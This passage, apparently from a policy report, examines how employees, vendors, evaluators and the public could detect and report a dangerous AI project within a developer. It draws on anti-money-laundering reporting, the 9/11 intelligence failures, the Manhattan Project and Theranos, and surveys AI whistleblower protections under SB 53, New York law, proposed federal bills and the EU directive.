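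Someone who can see several parts can connect them even when the records don't match. An internal auditor with access to two tented projects can notice that one team is building a tool that another team's safety case assumes does not exist, even if neither team's records contain anything a computer would match. But that access is also a security risk, because a thief who recruited the auditor would get everything the auditor could see. Common identifiers are safer for facts that someone anticipated, while broad access is more useful for the rest.

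A developer can sometimes avoid the problem by giving observers the information they lack. If it publishes the fingerprint of every model it uses internally, an evaluator can check whether the model it tested is among them. If it isn't, the evaluator has a worrying sign of its own to report, and an ordinary alarm rule can deal with it. Even unenforced public promises can help in the same way, as Musk's promise about Grok did for xAI's data workers.

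### What nobody knows

The five-observer example has precise answers because its figures are made up. Nobody knows what share of real AI projects are dangerous, and the answer depends heavily on that share. Five independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, give a 91% chance that a project is dangerous if one project in 100 is, 51% if one in 1,000 is, and 9% if one in 10,000 is.

Errors in the ratios are just as important, because they multiply. If the true ratio for each sign is 2 instead of 4, five signs raise the probability from 1% to 24%. The frequency of a sign in harmless projects should be fairly easy to measure. Most projects are presumably harmless, so a developer or regulator could count how often the sign appears in ordinary work. Measuring its frequency in dangerous projects would require a collection of known cases, which does not exist, and the agent incidents of 2026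 are a poor substitute. Developers could stage imitations of dangerous projects and count how many employees noticed and reported them, much as companies send their own staff fake phishing emails. That would at least measure willingness to report, though only for dangers the organizers had imagined.

Even the chance of finding large physical sites is uncertain. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to an owner. Much of the remaining 4.5 million probably can be too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. A site with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would be difficult to hide, but nobody can rule one out completely. It is hard to estimate from public information how small a site intelligence agencies could find by combining all their methods.

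A developer that wants to hide something will also adapt to the rule officials use. Pei and Strulovici (2020) model a potential offender who could commit several offenses, each with its own witness, and who faces a severe punishment if the accusations together make it likely that at least one offense occurred. In their model, the offender acts so that when one witness has seen an offense, the others are less likely to have seen one. The witnesses' reports then reveal little, and offenses are frequent. A developer could do something similar by moving work between vendors and teams. If it knew that officials would act only after four reports, it could make sure that no more than three people saw anything odd.

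A company could also make the signs less informative by spreading them to harmless projects. If it put every project in a tent, its employees would have no reason to find a tent suspicious. Officials can make both tactics harder by keeping their threshold secret and inspecting some projects that nobody has reported. Those inspections would also help conceal who had reported, for the reason Richter and Kusner describe.

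## What other fields show about secrets divided among many people

Nobody has measured how often partial observers catch a dangerous AI project, but people in other fields have tried to combine scattered knowledge for decades. Banks report suspicious customers, intelligence agencies piece together plots, and employees report fraud. The Manhattan Project and the blood-testing company Theranos divided knowledge on purpose, and enough has since become public to establish who knew what.

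### Millions of reports

A money launderer moves the proceeds of crime through many accounts until they look legitimate. Each bank sees only the payments into and out of its own customers' accounts, so almost every country requires banks to tell a national office about transactions they find suspicious. In the United States, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, or FinCEN. The bank describes the customer, the payments and its reasons for concern. It doesn't have to prove a crime, and it must not tell the customer about the report.

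FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million of these reports, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. That year, government agencies ran 63.9 million searches of FinCEN's database, which also holds routine reports of large cash payments. The filings mostly help investigators who already have a suspect. Criminal investigators at the US tax authority could find at least one filing about the main suspect in 88.6% of the cases they opened, but only 11.7% of their investigations began with a filing. A regulator looking for an AI project that nobody suspects would need filings to prompt an investigation, which is the less common use.

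Most of the reports banks file probably lead nowhere. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, found that the banks surveyed reviewed about 16 million alerts from their monitoring systems in 2017 and filed some 640,000 reports. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports drew follow-up questions from law enforcement. That figure understates how useful the reports are, because an investigator can read one without calling the bank. A better figure is hard to find. The US Government Accountability Office's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies usually don't record whether the reports were useful, so FinCEN can't tell banks which ones helped.

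Banks also have a reason to report transactions they don't really suspect, since regulators may fine them for missing a launderer but seldom punish a useless report. The economist Előd Takáts called this "crying wolf", because the important reports get lost among those filed only to avoid fines. Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025), in *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?*, looked for the effect in European Union data. Reports per head rose by almost 240% in the average country between 2006 and 2014. Countries with more reports did have more convictions, but the relationship disappeared once the analysis allowed for the general rise in both over time. The series is short and has gaps, so the analysis could have missed a modest benefit.

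An AI regulator could follow up on reports much more easily than FinCEN can. About 335,000 businesses file with FinCEN, while at most a few dozen companies train the largest models or host their training, so officials could telephone every company that sent a report. But if a law fined cloud providers for failing to report, they would probably start filing defensively too, and the number of reports would then be a poor measure of whether the law was working.

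### What pooling the data adds

In *Project Aurora* (2023), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, tested how much more money laundering banks could detect if they combined their records. Its researchers simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses, who used 29 financial institutions in six countries. They hid money-laundering networks in the data, then searched for them using one institution's records, one country's records, and all the records together.

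With a single institution's records, the fixed rules that banks commonly use caught at most 25% of the launderers. Machine learning caught more than twice as many from the same records. The best model, a neural network designed to analyse connections between accounts, caught about 80% when it had the data from all six countries. So a large part of the improvement came from better analysis, which a bank could adopt without sharing data. Two of the simpler models gained little from the additional data, mainly because the researchers trained all the models the same way instead of adapting each one to the task.

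The researchers then repeated the search with privacy protections. Encrypting everything was impractical because the encrypted data became too large, so they encrypted the personal details and added random noise to the payment data. A pooled international system still caught about 75% of launderers and produced up to 80% fewer false alarms than the fixed rules. In another arrangement, institutions kept their data and shared only what their models had learned from it. This system caught slightly less than 70% of launderers, cut false alarms by only 40%, and often missed the links between launderers. Partial observers of an AI project would lose accuracy in a similar way if they shared their conclusions instead of the facts behind them.

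All of these results come from synthetic data, in which every record was complete and in the same format, and launderers did not change their methods in response. BIS got a smaller effect in a later simulation with the Bank of England, *Project Hertha*, which covered 1.8 million accounts in one country. The operator of a payment system, which sees payments between all banks but knows little about the customers, on its own found 39% of the illicit accounts, while banks working separately found 44%. When the operator passed its findings to the banks, they found 12% more accounts, and 26% more when the launderers used a pattern that was new to the models. Similarly, an official with every cloud provider's billing records would see more projects than any one provider, but might still do worse than someone who knew a single customer well.

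There is less evidence from real banks. Five Dutch banks built a joint monitoring company to search their combined payments. It would alert each bank only about its own customers, according to ACAMS's *Dutch Banks Forge Ahead With Joint Transaction Monitoring*. *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* (O'Donoghue, 2024) reports that the banks decided in July 2024 to wind it down because its model conflicted with a new EU regulation. Singapore has had more success with COSMIC, which lets six large banks share information about risky customers, and is now expanding it. Singapore Polytechnic's *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* (2026) calls the early results encouraging but gives no figures. In the United States, banks may share suspicions voluntarily, but only about 65,000 of the 4.8 million reports mention information from another bank.

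Pooling works for payments because both banks record the same transfer, with the same amount and date. A data worker's task sheet and an evaluator's test result share no such details, so a computer would have little to match.

US investigators can also ask all the banks about a suspect at once. In fiscal 2025 they sent 1,065 requests about 6,883 suspects through FinCEN and got more than 64,000 positive matches. An AI regulator with one odd report about a company could ask every large cloud provider about that company in the same way. The providers would not have to judge what was suspicious, and the regulator would not need a permanent copy of their records.

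### Separate clues before 11 September

The official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001, published as *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004), found that several American agencies held information about the attackers but combined little of it. In January 2000 the CIA tracked Khalid al-Mihdhar to a meeting of al-Qaeda members in Malaysia and learned that he had a US visa. By March it knew that his companion, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. Neither man went on the US watchlist until late August 2001, less than three weeks before they helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

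In July 2001, an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote in a memo that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. He addressed it to managers at headquarters, but they did not see it until after the September 11 attacks. In August, agents in Minneapolis detained Zacarias Moussaoui, who wanted to learn to fly a jumbo jet despite having very little experience. The Minneapolis agents were alarmed even without the memo, but it would have given them a reason to think that Moussaoui was part of something larger, which was the sort of reason headquarters wanted.

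The commission argued that strict need-to-know rules are based on the mistaken assumption that someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. It also found that officials risked punishment for sharing too much but not for sharing too little. It wanted agencies to replace "need to know" with "need to share". Analysts would first write each report without the secret source, so that many people could read it. Readers who needed more could ask for it, and the system would log their requests. An AI company could do the same with a tented project by telling its whole safety staff that a model had shown a dangerous ability, without revealing the training method to anyone outside the project.

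People may also withhold information that the rules allow them to share. In August 2001 an FBI agent in New York, investigating al-Qaeda's bombing of the warship USS Cole, asked to join the search for Mihdhar. Colleagues refused because they thought rules separating intelligence from criminal work forbade it. The commission concluded that they had misread the rules. Staff at AI developers could easily misread a vague confidentiality policy in the same way, particularly after seeing colleagues lose their jobs over it.

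The commission's account benefits from hindsight, as the commission acknowledged. Its investigators knew the hijackers' names and could work backwards, while officials in 2001 had thousands of other leads. Wider sharing also increased the risk of leaks. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a junior army intelligence analyst, copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables from a network that the government had opened to many more users after the attacks, and gave them to WikiLeaks. A developer that gave all its staff access to its model weights would take the same risk for a much smaller benefit, since a person doesn't need the weights to understand a warning.

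### Who notices fraud

The best statistics on how insiders' secrets come out are about employees who steal from or cheat their employers. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases that the association's members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of them, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Tips have come first in every edition since 1996.

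Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%, while 14% were anonymous. Vendors and customers often see the other side of a transaction, such as an invoice that doesn't match what they delivered. An AI developer's suppliers are less well placed to notice a problem, because a cloud provider sees no such mismatch when its customer pays the correct bill.

Organisations with a formal way to report fraud lost a median of $100,000 per case and took 11 months to find it, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for those without one. The reporting channel may not explain all of the difference, since organisations that have one are probably more careful in general. Frauds found through tips had typically lasted a year, compared with six or seven months for those found by surveillance or automated monitoring, but tips uncovered far more cases. This gives AI companies some reason to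 keep channels open for people to report concerns, even as software takes over the monitoring.

ACFE warns that its cases include only frauds that somebody detected and a professional investigated, so tips may account for a smaller or larger share of all fraud. Theft is also easy to recognise, since a clerk who sees a colleague pay a fake supplier can tell that it is wrong without knowing the company's strategy. The 43% figure for tips is therefore probably too optimistic for AI projects whose danger nobody can recognise from one task.

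### The Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves, who directed the American project to build an atomic bomb, called compartmentalization "the very heart of security" in his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962). About 125,000 people worked on the project at its peak in 1944. After Hiroshima, Life magazine guessed that a few dozen people had known the project's full meaning and that perhaps a thousand others had known it involved atoms. Those figures were probably too low, given the number of physicists involved, but the great majority of workers clearly did not know. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, young women just out of high school watched dials and turned knobs, and learned only after the bombing that they had been enriching uranium.

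The Manhattan Project's official history records about 1,500 cases of loose talk and other leaks. In March 1944 a Cleveland newspaper described a mysterious town in New Mexico run by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, though few people seem to have followed it up. The Soviet Union learned much more from Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory who passed on details of the plutonium bomb. Oppenheimer had insisted that scientists there discuss their problems freely, which helped them finish the bomb but also helped the spies. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed, without help from spies, that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

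Some people noticed part of the Manhattan Project but could not act on what they saw. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in military spending, asked about an enormous plant in Washington State. The Secretary of War asked him to drop the matter, and he did. He got a full briefing only in April 1945, after he became president. Today, an official who noticed an AI company's spending on chips might be turned away just as easily if the law gave them no right to an answer.

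Compartmentalization also created a risk of accidents. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, recalled in the talk *Los Alamos from Below* that staff at Oak Ridge were storing enriched uranium in water without knowing that water makes a chain reaction possible with much less uranium. A visiting physicist, Emilio Segrè, saw the tanks and realised that the plant could have a deadly accident. Feynman went there to explain the physics, and the engineers redesigned the storage. The Oak Ridge staff could see the tanks but lacked the one fact they needed to recognise the danger, and Segrè could supply it only because he was allowed in.

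The photography company Kodak detected the first nuclear explosion by accident. In 1945, customers complained about spots on X-ray film, and a Kodak physicist, Julian Webb, traced the damage to cardboard packaging from a mill in Indiana. The radioactivity in the cardboard faded at a rate that ruled out radium, the usual cause. Webb concluded that fallout from the July test in New Mexico had got into the river water that the mill used. Kodak succeeded because its film was extremely sensitive to radiation, and because radium had ruined its film before, so it knew to check the packaging. But the bomb was public knowledge by the time Webb worked this out, and a few months earlier he probably could not have explained the spots.

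When fallout from nuclear tests in Nevada reached Kodak's factory in New York State in 1951, the company complained. The Atomic Energy Commission agreed to warn film manufacturers about future tests, but did not give the public the same warning. A supplier that detects something dangerous at an AI developer could also settle for protecting its own business.

Groves had wartime censorship, isolated towns and a workforce that mostly wanted to help win the war, and no AI company has these. But he needed 125,000 people because he had to build an industry from nothing, and a developer that already has its chips needs far fewer.

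### Theranos

Theranos, a Californian company that Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, promised to run hundreds of medical tests on a few drops of blood. Investors valued it at about $9 billion before the journalist John Carreyrou showed that the technology mostly didn't work. In *Bad Blood* (2018), Carreyrou describes how Holmes discouraged engineers and chemists from talking to each other. When the device failed, its lead engineer couldn't tell whether the hardware or the chemistry was at fault. Each group could believe that the other would fix the problem.

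The company later kept its laboratory in two parts, one with its own devices and one with ordinary commercial machines that did most of the testing. In December 2013, staff showed a state inspector only the part with commercial machines, and the inspector found minor problems. An evaluator who tests a weaker model than the one a developer uses internally could make the same mistake.

The insiders who exposed Theranos had jobs that let them check its test results against other evidence. Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung saw the devices fail quality checks and give results that disagreed with those from commercial machines. The laboratory's director also heard from doctors whose patients had received implausible results. A pathologist in Missouri who had never been inside the company gave the journalist John Carreyrou the tip that started his investigation. The pathologist had read a magazine profile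 of Theranos's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and his training made him doubt that anyone could do what it described. Carreyrou then compared former employees' accounts with those of doctors and patients in Arizona, and had his own blood tested by Theranos and by a competitor. He published his first article in October 2015. Cheung had written to the federal laboratory regulator the month before, and its inspectors found problems serious enough to put patients in immediate danger.

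Theranos had been testing patients' blood in pharmacies for two years by then. Compartmentalization was only one reason for the delay, because the company also used non-disclosure agreements, aggressive lawyers and private investigators. Its secret was also easier to expose than a dangerous AI model would be. Theranos was hiding a failure, which anyone could check by having a second blood sample tested elsewhere. A developer hiding a dangerous ability would have a product that worked, and outsiders could not test a model that the developer never released.

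### How long a secret lasts

David Robert Grimes, a physicist, tried to turn such cases into a formula in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a hidden cure for cancer would have involved too many people to stay secret. If N people know a secret and each has a probability p of exposing it in a given year, by accident or on purpose, the probability that it is out after t years is

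L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the N people gives the secret away in a given year. Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme (30,000 people, about six years), the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated (6,700 people, 25 years), and flawed forensic work at the FBI (500 people, six years). PRISM gave the lowest value, about one in 245,000 per person per year, and the FBI the highest, about one in 4,100. Even with the lowest value, a moon-landing hoax involving NASA's 411,000 workers would have had a 95% chance of exposure within 3.7 years. The chance of exposure would stay below 5% over five years only if no more than about 2,500 people knew.

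Oddly, the yearly rate in the formula's square brackets can never exceed 1, however many people know the secret, so the time needed for a 95% chance of exposure never falls below three years. Under the formula, even a secret shared with a billion people would have a 37% chance of lasting a year.

Critics have a more serious objection to how Grimes counted. The 30,000 people in the PRISM case are roughly the agency's whole workforce, and most of them had probably never heard of the programme. If only 1,000 had, the true p would be 30 times higher. The Tuskegee doctors published their results in medical journals for decades, so many readers had the facts. Peter Buxtun, a government health worker, complained to his superiors without success, and the study ended only after he took the story to a reporter in 1972. The formula doesn't account for people who know the facts and don't see what is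 wrong, or who speak and get no response.

For the Manhattan Project, the estimated chance of exposure depends heavily on who is counted as knowing the secret. At Grimes's lowest estimate of the yearly chance that any one person leaks, the chance of exposure within three years is 70% if all 125,000 workers count, but 1.2% if only the thousand who knew the work involved atoms do. The secret reached Moscow, but most Americans first heard of it when Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima, so whether it was kept also depends on whom it was being kept from.

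Grimes could also study only secrets that had come out, because nobody can list the ones that haven't. This makes secrets look harder to keep than they are. He assumed in effect that each of his three secrets had an even chance of lasting as long as it did. If only one in ten secrets like PRISM came out within six years, p would be about seven times lower. The two errors work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

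With Grimes's range for p, a tented AI project that 50 people understood would have between a 0.04% and a 2.4% chance of exposure in two years. Grimes made the formula for claims about hundreds of thousands of conspirators. Its figures for a team of 50 are too uncertain to rely on, but no plausible correction would make exposure certain.

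## Who is legally protected when they report

Whether someone exposes a secret depends partly on what they could lose by doing so. Whistleblower laws are meant to reduce that risk by forbidding employers to punish people who report certain things to certain recipients. If a company fires such a person anyway, they can sue for money or to get the job back. The laws vary widely in whom they protect, and a safety researcher at an AI developer has rights that a data worker or an outside tester lacks.

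### Lawbreaking and danger

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report that someone has broken a law. California's general statute, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, covers employees in every industry who tell a government agency or a manager about something they reasonably believe is illegal, but not employees who report a danger that breaks no law. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal research group LawAI, gives the example of a company that releases a model after safety tests show it can be coaxed into helping someone make a biological weapon. If the release is legal, section 1102.5 does not protect a tester who warns the government.

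Other laws protect reports of danger, usually a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, the whistleblower law for federal employees has used this standard for decades, and courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe. Protecting reports of danger matters in AI because a developer can take serious risks without breaking any law. Lawmakers can protect these reports directly, or they can outlaw more kinds of dangerous conduct so that reporting it counts as reporting a violation. California's SB 53 does some of each.

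### Employees in safety roles

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to "covered employees". According to the text in AGORA's archive, these are employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They may report if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that their company has broken SB 53, or that its activities, even if legal, pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

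It is unclear how many people this includes. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident, so a broad reading would cover anyone who works on information security. A narrow reading would cover only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risks. Courts may eventually settle the question, but until then employees can't be sure whether they are protected.

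The danger also has to meet SB 53's strict definition of catastrophic risk, for example by threatening more than 50 deaths in a single incident. LawAI notes that the definition may not cover a model that might kill hundreds of people in separate events, or a cyberattack that a human directs a model to carry out. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Luskin (2025) objects to this exclusion in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, because the atomic tests in Nevada were also lawful federal activity.

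SB 53's whistleblower rules are wider in one respect than its other duties. They cover catastrophic risks from any general-purpose model, as long as the company has trained, or begun to train, at least one model with more than 10^26 operations, so an employee of such a company could report a danger from a smaller model. The act does not apply to a company that never passes that threshold, and in January 2026 LawAI could name only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have passed it.

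San Francisco Public Press (2025) reported that SB 53 does not protect employees who speak up before harm occurs, except when they predict a catastrophe. This exception matters more than the article suggests, because a covered employee may report any catastrophic danger they have reasonable cause to foresee. The definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly requires actual harm, determines who is covered, not what they may report. But it is hard to foresee with any confidence that a new technology will cause 50 deaths. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, told the newspaper that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball".

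Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reports. The company must update the person who reported every month on its investigation, and every quarter it must show the reports and its responses to its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. Employees can use the channel if they believe "in good faith" that there is a danger or a breach, which is a lower standard than reasonable cause. LawAI points out that if the company identifies someone who reported in good faith but without reasonable cause, SB 53 gives that person no claim for retaliation. The act does not forbid companies to look for the sender, and they may well succeed if only a few people can use the channel.

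Under SB 53, an employee who sues has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have punished the employee even without the report. This rule helps employees because an employer can usually offer another reason for the punishment. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53's rule would probably not have helped her, since her concerns are unlikely to meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

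Luskin criticises SB 53 for not explicitly providing for back pay or damages, though LawAI thinks the remedies already in California's Labor Code apply. Both would probably agree that the state's penalty for retaliation is weak, since it can fine a company at most $10,000, compared with $1 million for other breaches of the act.

### Other employees

SB 53 does not protect an ordinary engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law. It does add to the violations that engineer can report under section 1102.5, and LawAI considers this addition one of the act's main achievements. These violations include a large developer's failure to follow its own safety framework or to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. An engineer who knows that the company skipped a test it had promised can report that without having to estimate how many people might die.

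California courts also let employees sue over a dismissal that violates public policy, as Luskin notes. But even a lawyer may find it hard to predict whether a particular warning would be protected, so the right to sue offers little reassurance to someone deciding whether to send one.

New York's general law gives more protection. The state's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, follows much of SB 53 after late amendments, but it relies on section 740 of the state's Labor Law to protect whistleblowers. Section 740 covers any private-sector employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a breach of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. According to LawAI, the danger can be to a single person. Employees can report to a supervisor or a public body, but they must normally try to tell the employer first unless, for example, the danger is imminent.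 Once the RAISE Act takes effect, they will also be able to report breaches of it, such as failure to notify the state of a critical safety incident within 72 hours. However, section 740 is mainly useful to people who work in New York, and most leading developers have their headquarters in California.

No federal law specifically protected AI whistleblowers when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026. The most ambitious proposal is Senator Chuck Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It would protect people who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. They could report to a manager, a regulator, law enforcement or Congress. The bill also covers security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, so it would have protected OpenAI staff who complained to their managers about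 lax security. A whistleblower who won a claim would get their job back and double their lost pay.

The bill has sponsors from both parties, but Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026) lists no action on it in the year after the Senate sent it to committee in May 2025. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave these protections their best chance of a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass. Congress usually settles the bill's final text in December.

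The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, takes the narrower approach. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft would protect employees who report violations of federal AI laws. For three years, it would also stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development. If a court decided that those laws included SB 53's whistleblower rules, safety staff in California could lose their protection for reporting dangers that break no law. New York's section 740 would probably remain enforceable because it applies to every industry.

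Many observers doubted that the draft would pass the House, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. In July the draft's sponsors introduced a separate bill on the most advanced models, the FRONTIER Act, which the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) described as part of the same framework. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists that bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

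Federal law bars Pentagon contractors from punishing employees who tell certain officials about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. This may protect some AI employees, since several AI developers have had Pentagon contracts, but it is unclear how far it covers concerns unrelated to the contract. In 2026 the House took up a bill to extend the law to reprisals ordered by federal employees (Congressional Record, 2026).

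### Contractors

Developers often use contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations, but both SB 53 and section 1102.5 cover only employees. LawAI thinks a contractor who has worked full-time for one company for a long time might persuade a court that they are legally an employee. Few people would want to rely on that argument before reporting.

SB 53 originally covered contractors. The Assembly committee's July 2025 analysis described protections for "employees and contractors". *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the legislature's analysis of the version amended on 5 September, mentions only employees. San Francisco Public Press compared the texts and found that the amendments also removed board members and corporate officers. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, said he couldn't recall the details of the late changes, and his office declined to say who had been involved.

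The newspaper is right that the bill became much weaker in terms of who is covered, but two other changes strengthened it. A draft that LawAI examined earlier in 2025 required a risk to more than 100 people, while the final act requires a risk to more than 50. That draft also prohibited only company rules and policies that prevent whistleblowing. LawAI warned that this might not cover individual non-disclosure agreements, and the final act adds the word "contract" to the prohibition.

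That ban on gagging contracts applies only to covered employees. American courts generally enforce contracts signed by competent adults, though they sometimes refuse to enforce a non-disclosure agreement against a genuine whistleblower. A contractor can't know in advance what a court would decide, so even an unenforceable agreement may keep them quiet. The Office of Sen. Chris Coons (2025) cited the chilling effect of such agreements as a reason for the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would prevent contracts from waiving a person's rights. The bill would also stop companies from forcing whistleblowers into private arbitration before they can seek relief.

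Grassley's original bill already covers current and former independent contractors. Sayidali and colleagues say the defence bill amendment extends protection to contractors, but it seems to add less in this respect than they suggest. New York's section 740 also covers independent contractors.

Trade-secret law is a separate obstacle. Since 2016, a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer has been immune from trade-secret claims if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not expressly cover reports of dangers that break no law. Grassley's bill protects only "lawful" acts and contains no trade-secret exemption, so a company could argue that an engineer who revealed its training method to report such a danger had lost the bill's protection. Congress could prevent that argument by extending the immunity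 to these reports.

### Vendors' employees

A data worker employed by a vendor in California can use section 1102.5 against the vendor, probably even if the report concerns lawbreaking by the vendor's customer. But if that customer is a developer that cancels the whole contract, as Meta did with Sama, the worker has no obvious claim against the developer. Courts sometimes treat two companies as joint employers of the same person, and Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) raises that possibility for service providers' staff. However, a developer that communicates only through a vendor's dashboard could dispute that it employs the vendor's workers.

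Grassley's bill would help with only part of this problem. It would bind whoever pays the worker, so a vendor could not fire someone for writing to Congress about a developer. But it would protect internal reports only if they went to people at the worker's own employer, so a data worker who wrote directly to the developer's safety team would apparently be unprotected.

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws that they learned about through their work. This includes the self-employed, volunteers, and anyone working under the direction of a contractor, subcontractor or supplier. The directive also protects the company the person works for, and relatives and colleagues who might suffer for the report. The forms of retaliation it prohibits include cancelling a contract for goods or services.

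Since 2 August 2026 the directive has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents, so a developer that ignores a grave danger may be breaking the law. The directive does not protect reports of danger as such, but a worker who reported that danger would then be reporting a breach. The directive also overrides non-disclosure agreements if the person had reasonable grounds to think revealing the information was necessary to expose the breach. It protects people who go to the press only in limited cases, such as imminent danger to the public or a failure by the authorities to respond in time. SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even in an emergency.

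The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously in any official EU language, and officials can send follow-up questions through an encrypted inbox. These are especially useful when the person has seen only a fragment, because an official may know which missing detail matters. The directive gives people who report to an EU body the same protection as those who report to a national authority.

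Someone in Nairobi can send a message through the tool, but the directive may be of little use to them. A Kenyan worker with a Kenyan employer would struggle to enforce European employment protection in Kenya, and many of the workers whom the supplier rules seem to fit best are outside Europe.

### Outside evaluators

Evaluators are usually more likely to face retaliation from the developer whose model they test than from their own employer. METR has little reason to fire someone for criticising OpenAI, but OpenAI could refuse METR access to its next model. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not protect evaluation organisations from this, whether they make a report or help with a government investigation. The act's ban on gagging contracts does not cover them either, so a developer can still ask an evaluator to sign an agreement not to tell a regulator about a danger that breaks no law.

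LawAI's earlier paper recommended covering independent testers, even unpaid ones, because they are well placed to notice new risks. Grassley's bill would cover a freelance tester whom the developer pays, but not an unpaid one. The EU directive could protect both an evaluation organisation and its staff if their report concerns a breach of the AI Act. Ending a testing agreement early would presumably count as retaliation, but a developer could more easily defend not offering another.

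The laws also do little to protect employees who talk to evaluators. SB 53's list of recipients does not include outside testing organisations, so an employee who gives METR a worrying test result isn't making a protected report, even if METR could understand the result better than the Attorney General could. OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October gives employees a reason to care about this gap. A law could close it by adding government-approved evaluators to the list.

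### Members of the public

Someone who doesn't work for or with a developer needs a place to send information more than protection from being fired. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to let anyone report a critical safety incident. The report gives the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model, which an outsider could seldom know. The office must review reports from developers, but it only "may" review those from the public.

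The incidents that bystanders encountered in 2026 probably did not meet the definition, since even the break-in at Hugging Face apparently caused no injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would count any loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one was injured, which would make Hugging Face's case much easier to report.

In their November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report, Singer and colleagues say that how California sorts incident information is one of the early choices that will shape how it manages AI risk for years. They also conclude that the state still needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for reports from covered employees. The reports are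 exempt from California's public records law, which protects the people who sent them but prevents outsiders from checking whether the state acted on them.

### What someone can reasonably believe from a fragment

Nearly all of these laws require a reasonable belief, but the belief can turn out to be wrong. For federal employees, courts ask whether a neutral observer could reach the same conclusion from the facts the employee knew or could easily have found out. If California's courts took the same approach, a worker on a tented project would not lose protection for failing to discover what the company had hidden, but the facts the worker knew would still have to point to a danger.

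These laws would not protect many partial observers. The chemist on Project Juniper, who was told to mark refusals down, should have put the chance of a harmful purpose at just under 2%, so a court would be unlikely to find that the chemist reasonably believed the developer was building a tool for poisoners. The five observers in the earlier worked example had the same problem. An official who received all five reports would have good reason to act, but none of the five observers could be confident of protection. Joint evidence is even harder to fit into these laws, because an evaluator who knows the serial number of the model it tested doesn't suspect anything.

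People could form a stronger belief by comparing what they know, but SB 53 protects a disclosure to a colleague only if that colleague is a covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. Without that protection, an engineer who asks a friend on another tented project whether something looks odd there is breaking the company's confidentiality rule.

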